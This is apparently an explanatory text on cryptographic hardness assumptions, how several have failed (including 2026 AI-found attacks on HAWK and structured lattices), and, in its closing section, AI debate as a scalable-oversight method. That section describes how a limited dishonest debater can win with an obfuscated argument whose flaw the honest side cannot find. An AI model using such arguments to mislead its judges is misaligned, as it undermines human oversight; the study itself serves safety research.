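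Factoring shows the difference between the worst case and the average case. Half of all whole numbers are even and a third are divisible by 3, so a factor of a randomly chosen number is usually easy to find. To make a number that is hard to factor, cryptographers multiply two large primes. Whoever chooses the primes also knows the factors, which Bob needs to decrypt.

### One-way functions

A one-way function provides hard problems together with their solutions. Anyone can compute f(x) from x quickly, but if x is random, no polynomial-time program given f(x) can find an input that produces the same output, except with negligible probability. Candidates include multiplying two large primes and Rabin's squaring.

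In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that most of cryptography is impossible without one-way functions. For a cipher with a short key, the argument resembles the key-testing attack. It uses the function that takes a key and a much longer message and outputs the message and its ciphertext. If Eve could invert this function, she could take a ciphertext and one of two random candidate messages and look for a key that encrypts the message to that ciphertext. She would often find one for the right message and almost never for the wrong one. So if the cipher is secure, the function is one-way.

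Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Luby proved the converse, that any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator. The construction is simplest when the function f rearranges the n-bit strings, so that a random x gives a random f(x). The generator then needs only one more bit that Eve cannot predict. Goldreich and Levin had already found one, the XOR of the bits of x at a random set r of positions. The seed consists of x and r and has 2n bits, while the output consists of f(x), r and the new bit and has 2n + 1 bits.

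Suppose Eve has a program that predicts the new bit 90% of the time. To find the first bit of x, she runs it on a random set r, then again after adding position 1 to r, or removing it if it was already there. If both predictions are correct, their XOR is the first bit of x. Both are correct at least 80% of the time, so she repeats this with many random sets and takes the majority result. She recovers the other bits of x the same way, which inverts f.

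This breaks down if the program is right only 51% of the time, because two predictions in a row are then too unreliable. Goldreich and Levin solved this by having Eve guess one of the two answers instead of computing it. She guesses the answers for 20 random sets. Combining these sets in every possible way gives her about a million sets whose answers follow from her guesses, so she needs the program only for the other half of each pair. There are about a million ways to guess 20 bits, so she can try them all and check each resulting x by computing f(x).

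A general one-way function may produce some outputs much more often than others, which makes the full construction far more complicated. Even so, secure ciphers with short keys exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds, each consistent with what researchers had proved. It illustrates them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse must then present the answer to the class.

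| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares | Cryptography with short keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Gauss solves any problem whose answer is easy to check | None |
| Heuristica | NP has hard problems, but finding them is also hard | He may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day | None of practical use |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to generate, but not with their solutions | He stumps Gauss but can't solve the problem either | None |
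| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | He wins | Shared-key ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | He and a favourite pupil agree on a problem and its answer in front of Gauss, who still can't solve it | Almost everything |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, but ciphers with short keys exist only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best" because every known system depended on factoring, discrete logarithms or closely related problems.

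Computers have since become good at solving many NP problems that arise in practice, such as scheduling, without endangering cryptography. Computational Complexity's *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024) observes that we therefore seem to live in both Heuristica and Cryptomania, although Impagliazzo's definitions make the two incompatible. In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average for every efficient way of generating them, including the ways cryptographers make keys, which is a much stronger condition than being able to solve the problems that industry happens to produce.

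### Making random problems as hard as the hardest ones

Goldwasser and Micali had proved that, for any given product of two primes, recognising squares is about as hard on average as in the worst case. But the problem might still be much easier for some products than for others, and Bob could happen to choose an easy one.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a stronger connection for lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. When a lattice has hundreds of dimensions and the given vectors are long, it can be very hard to find short vectors between its points. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of a certain problem can find nearly shortest vectors in every lattice of a given dimension. The random instances are therefore hard if finding such vectors is hard in even one family of lattices.

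Oded Regev proved a similar theorem in 2005 for a problem called learning with errors, which many newer public-key systems rely on. Someone has a secret list of numbers and publishes equations about them, each slightly wrong. With two secret numbers a and b and arithmetic modulo 17, the equations might be:

- 2a + 5b ≈ 10
- 11a + 3b ≈ 13
- 6a + 9b ≈ 2

The solution is a = 4 and b = 7, which gives 9, 14 and 2. Without the errors, anyone could solve such a system by adding and subtracting multiples of the equations. But those steps also combine the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors grow too large to recover the answer. Regev showed that a fast method for solving random systems of this kind would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest sets of vectors in any lattice.

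Even with this reduction, a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that lattice cryptography is secure. The lattice problem is to find vectors within some factor of the shortest possible, which is NP-hard for small factors. The factors in Regev's theorem are much larger, and Koblitz and Menezes argue that nobody has seriously studied how hard the problem is for those. The reduction is also extremely loose. For one reasonable choice of parameters, the lattice algorithm would take 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as the attack it is built from. A practical attack on learning with errors would then yield only a lattice algorithm too slow to run, so the theorem guarantees nothing for keys of that size. It is still evidence that choosing the equations at random doesn't introduce a weakness of its own.

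### Choosing what to assume

Goldreich argues that if Alice simply assumed her cipher was secure, nobody would know whether the definition of security can be met at all. A proof by reduction still needs an unproved assumption, but it replaces a new and complicated one with an older and simpler one, which researchers in other fields may also have tried to refute. Mathematicians, for example, studied factoring long before it had any use in cryptography.

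It should also be possible to find out if an assumption is false. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) classifies assumptions by how difficult it would be to expose a false one through a public challenge. If the assumption that factoring is hard were false, this would be easy to expose, because anyone can publish a product of two large primes, and a solver can prove success by announcing the primes. The assumption that squares are hard to recognise also allows a challenge. Bob can publish 100 encrypted bits, and someone who decrypts them all correctly almost certainly did not guess them.

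Other assumptions state that any program that produces a certain output must "know" a certain secret. Refuting one requires presenting a program and showing that nobody can extract the secret from it. A list of solved puzzles cannot show this. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it derives a property that is hard to falsify from an assumption that is easy to falsify.

Cryptographers also prefer assumptions they can state without mentioning the scheme. Otherwise the assumption may be little more than a claim that the scheme is secure, in which case the proof adds almost nothing.

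The most widely used ciphers don't meet these standards very well. Naor's leading example of a task without a good challenge is designing an efficient block cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Katz acknowledges that the security of AES doesn't reduce neatly to a concise mathematical assumption, but he considers it reasonable to trust such ciphers because cryptographers have examined them intensively for years.

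### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes think cryptographers expect too much from these proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to misleading papers. Their 2019 survey collects 15 years of examples.

One example concerns the generator from the previous section, which repeatedly squares a number and outputs its last binary digit. An asymptotic theorem allows more than one digit per squaring, and some authors took it to mean that nine were safe with a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best available concrete bounds. One bound covered only attackers whose running time was less than a huge negative number, so it guaranteed no security.

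Another example is Bluetooth, where a security proof covered a slightly different system from the one in use. Two devices agree on a key using a version of Diffie–Hellman in which each sends the other a point (x, y). Both then display a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In his 2009 proof, Yehuda Lindell computed this number from both coordinates, but real devices used only x. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both y coordinates with 0 without changing the displayed numbers. In many implementations, each device then computes a key of 0 if its secret number is even. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time, and the attacker then knows the shared key.

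Proofs can also be wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent cases, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences, Crypto and Eurocrypt. They blame the pressure to publish and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

Such an error lasted 14 years in the proof of OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering. Phillip Rogaway published the method and its proof in 2004, and OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that after seeing the encryption of a single message, most of which she knows, Eve can forge another that Bob will accept. Within three weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to recover entire plaintexts.

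OCB2 uses one version of a component for the last block of a message and another for the blocks before it. The component is secure only if nobody uses both versions with the same settings. But if Eve shortens a ciphertext, a middle block becomes the last one, and Bob breaks this rule when he decrypts it. The proof had overlooked this case. The flaw was not in the underlying block cipher, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) proposes repairs and proves them secure. The related methods OCB1 and OCB3 were unaffected.

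Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the original critique "utterly wrong" and said it contained basic philosophical mistakes. He defends the theoretical approach more fully in his survey of the field. He argues that an attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for situations the designer did not foresee, so intuition and experience with past attacks are poor guides. The only assumption about an attacker that Goldreich considers justified is a limit on computing power. He adds that practice needs more than theory, but that people without sound foundations cannot judge practical proposals.

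The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs force designers to be precise and can rule out whole classes of attack, but they would prefer to call the proofs "arguments" so that users don't expect mathematical certainty. The Communications of the ACM article *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* likewise warns that a proof applies only if people implement the scheme correctly and use it in the situations the proof covers.

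OCB2 offers some support to both sides. Its proof gave users false confidence for 14 years and may have discouraged others from looking for attacks. But Koblitz and Menezes want users to rely more on traditional codebreaking, which also failed to break OCB2 in those 14 years. Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw by rereading the proof.

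## How the hardness assumptions have fared

OCB2 failed because of a mistake in its design and its proof, though the block cipher inside it remained secure. Other ciphers have failed because computers became powerful enough to try every key, or because someone found a fast way to solve a problem the designers had thought was hard. Engineers can repair a faulty design or lengthen a key that has become too short. But if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, no reasonable key length helps, and users have to switch to a cipher based on a different problem.

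### Keys that became too short

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine used exhaustive search, which required no new idea about the cipher. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and had covered roughly a quarter of the possible keys when it reached the right one. The longer keys of AES put such a search out of reach again.

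RSA keys have become too short mainly because mathematicians found better ways to factor. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit product of two primes, now called RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129 in eight months with about 600 volunteers and read the message. Rivest's estimate had assumed the methods of 1977, but the team used one from the 1980s. The new method still took more than polynomial time, so longer keys made RSA safe again.

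A team factored the 829-bit number RSA-250 in 2020. In 2026 the 862-bit RSA-260 was factored, and the 896-bit RSA-896 was factored 16 days later with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the method behind the RSA records from 1996 to 2020, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as RSA-250. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. The two 2026 records therefore don't threaten such keys, unless someone has a much better method than the sieve.

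### Assumptions that turned out to be false

Merkle and Hellman based a public-key cipher of 1978 on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. In a toy version, Bob starts with the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14. Each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones, so he can split any total by repeatedly taking the largest number that fits. He disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 31, which gives the public list 3, 20, 26, 21. To send 1011, Alice adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends 50. Bob multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and divides by 31 to get a remainder of 23. That is 14 + 7 + 2, so the message is 1011.

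The knapsack problem is one of the hardest in NP. Merkle and Hellman built their cryptosystem on easy lists of numbers in disguise and assumed that these were as hard to solve as arbitrary lists, but they had no reduction to support this. In 1982 Shamir found a polynomial-time method for undoing the disguise. His method did not make the general problem any easier.

A more recent example is SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Its security depended on a secret map between two elliptic curves being hard to find. Alice also had to publish where her map sends certain points, because Bob needed that information to compute the shared key. In July 2022, after cryptographers had studied the design for eleven years, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the map from those extra points. Their program took about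 an hour on one core of an ordinary processor to break the smallest version of SIKE. Finding such a map without the extra points still seems to be hard.

The assumptions behind RSA and Diffie–Hellman are false for an attacker with a large enough quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that such a machine could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time. To factor 33, for example, it could work with the powers of 5, whose remainders when divided by 33 are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, after which they repeat. The cycle has length 10, and the remainder halfway through is 23. The greatest common divisor of 23 − 1 and 33 is 11, which is one of the factors. For real keys, the cycle is astronomically long. Finding its length is the only step that is impractical for an ordinary computer, and a quantum computer could do it quickly. Nobody has publicly demonstrated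 a quantum computer large enough to do this for the keys in use.

Because such a machine may be built, NIST began publishing standards for post-quantum cryptography in 2024. These systems run on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks by quantum ones. Two of the main standards are ML-KEM, which lets strangers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. Both rely on lattice problems being hard to solve.

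### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

HAWK, another lattice-based scheme, was a candidate for a further signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on it in 60 hours. The model had previously found many errors in cryptographic software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* distinguishes those errors, in which programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly, from HAWK's weakness, which is in the algorithm and therefore affects even a perfect implementation.

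The model found a nontrivial automorphism, an unexpected symmetry of the lattice. According to CyberScoop, this halves HAWK's effective key strength. A thousand machines that each perform a billion steps a second would take about 10¹⁹ years to break a scheme with 128 bits of security, but only about seven months to break one with 64 bits. Doubling the key length would restore the lost security, but Anthropic noted that it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported.

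The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES. Full AES scrambles each block of data in at least ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the attack on seven rounds is now 200 to 800 times faster. Even an 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits, and the attack does not extend to full AES.

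Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes the human work as mostly project management, simple prompts and checking. Checking was much easier for HAWK than for AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours, so anyone can test it by running the code. The AES attack is infeasible to run to completion, and even a computer-checked proof of its speed helps only if experts agree that the theorem states the right claim.

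### Two assumptions about everyday algorithms

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had conjectured that no method could lower the exponent. They had conjectured the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns, for which a simple method takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

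Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, even if the new method has no extra overhead. For the route problem, the saving would reach half the steps only with 2²⁰⁰⁰ towns.

The main ciphers in use do not rely on either conjecture, but some theoretical designs do. Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan used conjectures of this kind to construct proofs of work, which are puzzles whose solutions show that someone has used a certain amount of computing time. Their reduction from 3SUM is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that a solver needs about n² steps. Someone could restate the guarantee with an exponent of 1.9992, but it is now hard to be confident that the exponent won't fall further. Like Merkle's puzzles, such designs were never meant to give more than a polynomial gap between the honest user's work and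 the attacker's.

### Structured lattices

A system of 256 learning-with-errors equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 coefficients, which makes keys large. Structured lattices save space by reusing coefficients. For example, the numbers 2 and 5 give the coefficients for both 2a − 5b and 5a + 2b, and in the same way 256 numbers can give the coefficients for all 256 equations. Ring-LWE uses a single block of this kind, and Module-LWE, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, uses several. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks treat these structured lattices as if they were generic.

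On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits the structure. If the number of blocks stays fixed while their size n grows, the algorithm takes n^(c × log n) steps for some constant c. This is called quasi-polynomial time. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Earlier attacks took exponential time, so the new one must win once n is large enough. The table uses invented formulas, 2^(n/2) for an old attack and 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²) for a new one, to show how this can happen without any danger to small keys:

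| Block size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers, received the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks are also infeasible, but they need vastly fewer operations.

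Experts describe the damage differently. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the attack would be impractical even on a large one. Under the textbook definition, which considers only polynomial-time attackers, a quasi-polynomial attack does not refute the assumption. But cryptographers had expected the computation needed for an attack to grow exponentially with n, and for a quantum attacker it doesn't. Ryan thinks the strength of the standard keys needs reassessing and advises people who already use them to do nothing for now. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break.

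Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices, and no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that systems based on generic lattices are safe from quantum computers. It also asks AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent, since a failed attack is evidence only if others know how hard someone tried. Other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

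Before the release, Charles Hoskinson, who knew of the result, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and hard to invert, so he could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it early. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono recovered the title by having two AI models guess plausible titles until one matched. One-way functions are hard to invert on random inputs, but the title of a paper on lattices is predictable enough to guess.

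### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December three US agencies, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it was unclear at the time whether the agencies meant the lattice result.

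They did not. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found other weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports. By 6 December the public record looked like this:

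| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, according to both companies |
| Which algorithms have them? | Not public |
| How much faster are the new attacks? | Not public |
| How do the attacks work? | The companies are withholding this |

Post-quantum standards replace public-key systems such as RSA and Diffie–Hellman but leave shared-key ciphers such as AES in place, so a weakness in AES would not be a reason to adopt the new standards sooner. The NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but it did not claim that anyone had broken them. It suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that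 cannot yet change, so it probably did not expect keys of that size to be broken soon.

The agencies recommended lattice-based standards two days after Anthropic had published its attack on structured lattices. Eight technology companies supported the recommendation in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). CIRG had already given the main argument for it, which is that a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer operations than the lattice attack needs, so waiting for something better than lattices would leave people using the weaker systems.

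Rumours circulated for a week before the agencies spoke. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that several sources had made him virtually certain that AI companies held unpublished results in cryptography, but that he was much less sure what the results were. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) distinguished a theoretical result he knew was coming, the lattice paper, from endless rumours of immediately dangerous attacks. In their statement, the companies confirmed that they held unpublished weaknesses, but they did not confirm any particular rumour, such as a break of RSA or of the signatures that protect Bitcoin.

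Outsiders cannot check the discoveries either. A company could demonstrate an attack without publishing the method by solving a public challenge of the kind Naor described, but this would reveal which algorithm is weak. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirmed that the company had been briefed and said it was "a big deal", but gave no details.

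### Proofs that a problem is hard

AI models have also begun to prove that problems are hard. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers can take substantially fewer than n²·²⁵ steps. Aaronson had not expected such a lower bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Cryptography needs a stronger kind of bound, since an attack that takes n²·²⁵ steps is feasible.

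VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved the day before, does rule out polynomial growth in the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, but the determinant's minus signs let terms cancel in a way that makes it fast to compute.

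Anthropic's bound, as Aaronson gives it, works out to roughly n^((log n)^(1/3)) operations, ignoring an unspecified constant in the exponent. OpenAI's, which he also gives, is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. With natural logarithms, the exponent in Anthropic's bound is about 1.9 when n is a thousand and 2.7 when n is a billion. The exponent grows without limit, which is enough for the theorem, but the bound would be of little use for choosing a key length.

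The theorem also does not provide a one-way function. It covers only programs that add and multiply numbers, while Eve's programs can also examine and rearrange individual bits, which might allow a shortcut. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic has since proved the hypothesis, but nobody has proved the converse of Bürgisser's implication.

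Even a bound that covered all programs would not necessarily be enough for cryptography. Richard Lipton found in 1991 that computing permanents modulo a large prime is about as hard for random tables as for the worst ones, so hard problems of this kind are easy to generate. But Alice has no evident way to pick a random-looking table whose permanent she already knows. She would be like Professor Grouse in Pessiland, who can stump Gauss but can't present the answer.

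P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, despite rumours that AI models were close to solving it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove the hardness assumptions on which computational security relies.

### After an assumption fails

Rabin's reduction shows that recovering messages from his cipher is as hard as factoring. If Eve found a fast way to factor, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer give Bob a reason to think the cipher is secure. Eve could also read Bob's messages, because the factors are all he needs to decrypt them. For other schemes, solving the hard problem may not lead directly to an attack. Such a scheme might remain unbroken for years, but people would have lost the evidence that led them to trust it.

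A failed assumption also exposes old messages. The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt once they can. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records over a connection that relies on RSA in 2034, and the records should stay private for 25 years. If someone can break the connection's keys in 2045, the last 14 years of privacy are lost, and the hospital cannot restore them. According to a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, some secrets will leak if the years needed to replace a system plus the years its messages must stay secret exceed the years until someone breaks it.

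Signatures are different because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2045 cannot use them to trick someone in 2034. Ryan gives this as the reason ML-KEM is already in most web browsers and servers while ML-DSA is still rare. But many devices check signatures on software updates with a scheme built into their hardware. If that scheme fails, an attacker can sign a malicious update, and the owner may have to replace the device.

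Replacing cryptography takes years even when the replacement exists. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change signatures on those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had recommended in March finishing by 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. Basu and Sabin found that many organisations don't know which algorithms they use.

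CIRG recommends hybrid systems for the transition. Alice and Bob agree on one key with an older method and on another with ML-KEM, then compute the key they use from both. Eve has to break both methods to read their messages. CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more public-key systems based on different problems, even if they are less efficient, and wants engineers to build products that let them swap algorithms quickly.

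No mathematical discovery can expose a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. Neither a quantum computer nor a proof that P = NP would help anyone read the Soviet passages that the Venona analysts marked as unrecoverable. This protection holds only if the key is truly random and reaches the recipient by a secure route. If Alice sends Bob the pad over a connection protected by RSA, anyone who records the connection and later breaks RSA can read everything she encrypted with the pad.

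## AI debate: from unlimited to limited debaters

A one-time pad protects a message from an opponent with unlimited computing power. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. The first theory of AI debate also allowed the opponent unlimited computing power, but gave the honest system the same power. Researchers then found that the honest system could lose if both systems had limited computing power.

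### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, so someone must be able to recognise them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can still judge the results, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. The paper compares these two kinds of task with P, whose problems are easy to solve, and NP, whose solutions are easy to check. For still harder tasks, people may be unable to recognise a good result.

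*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But having lawyers read every contract the system writes during training would be far too expensive. If the lawyers only skim, they will reward contracts that look good. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks too complex to check directly.

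### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists had already studied how a weak checker can supervise a powerful but untrustworthy helper. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and one of their examples uses squares modulo a composite number, as Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme does.

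Suppose the prover claims that 6 is not a square modulo 77, and the verifier doesn't know the factors of 77. The verifier picks a random number x that shares no factor with 77, tosses a coin to choose between x² and 6x² modulo 77, and sends the result to the prover, who must say which it is. If 6 is not a square, then x² is a square and 6x² is not, so a powerful prover can always tell them apart. If 6 is a square, both are random squares, and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 such questions, however much computing power the prover has.

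Shamir later proved that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PCP theorem shows how to write out the solution to any NP problem so that just three randomly chosen bits give a verifier useful evidence about whether the solution is correct.

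These methods translate a computation into algebra, which requires an exact description of every step. Nobody has such a description of how a lawyer decides whether a clause is fair. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. The debaters may predict the oracle's answers as often as they like, and theorists count how many times the judge has to query it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false for computations that depend on a black box. A weak judge can still check such computations if two provers compete.

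### The 2018 proposal

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The debaters are again called Alice and Bob, although they are now opponents.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't need to hear every argument about every destination. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

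To see what debate could achieve in theory, the paper replaces the judge with a polynomial-time program. If only Alice speaks, the judge can decide problems in NP, because she can present a solution for the judge to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide whether Alice has a statement that Bob cannot refute. Each further statement adds another such layer. With a polynomial number of statements and optimal play on both sides, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as the question of who wins such a game.

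The paper's example is counting primes. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice says 19. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is false, and Bob challenges that one:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
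| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | The judge checks |

The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers and test whether 51 is prime. Alice loses because 51 is 3 × 17. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the same debate takes 200 rounds instead of six, and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob has to know the true counts, which would take him about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method the paper cites.

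Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, or be unable to follow arguments that use unfamiliar concepts.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 77 were prime, 2⁷⁶ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. It leaves 9, so 77 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 11.

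Now suppose the number is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes. Bob runs a similar test and knows it is composite. Alice says it is prime. She splits the possible divisors into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain an actual divisor, and claims neither does. Bob knows at least one of these two claims is false, but he has to choose which to challenge. Alice then splits the range he chooses in the same way.

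After about a thousand rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides the original number. If Bob has been guessing, it almost certainly doesn't, and Alice wins. If he could reliably choose the right range, he could factor the original number in about a thousand steps, so he can win only by solving the problem that RSA depends on. Alice doesn't need to know the factors to make her argument.

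In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can feasibly find. They give a similar example with the published number RSA-2048, though they doubt it would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a divisor proves nothing.

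They also show how to build such an argument in formal logic for any false claim X. Alice picks a statement Y that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

- Y implies X.
- If Y implies X, then X is true.

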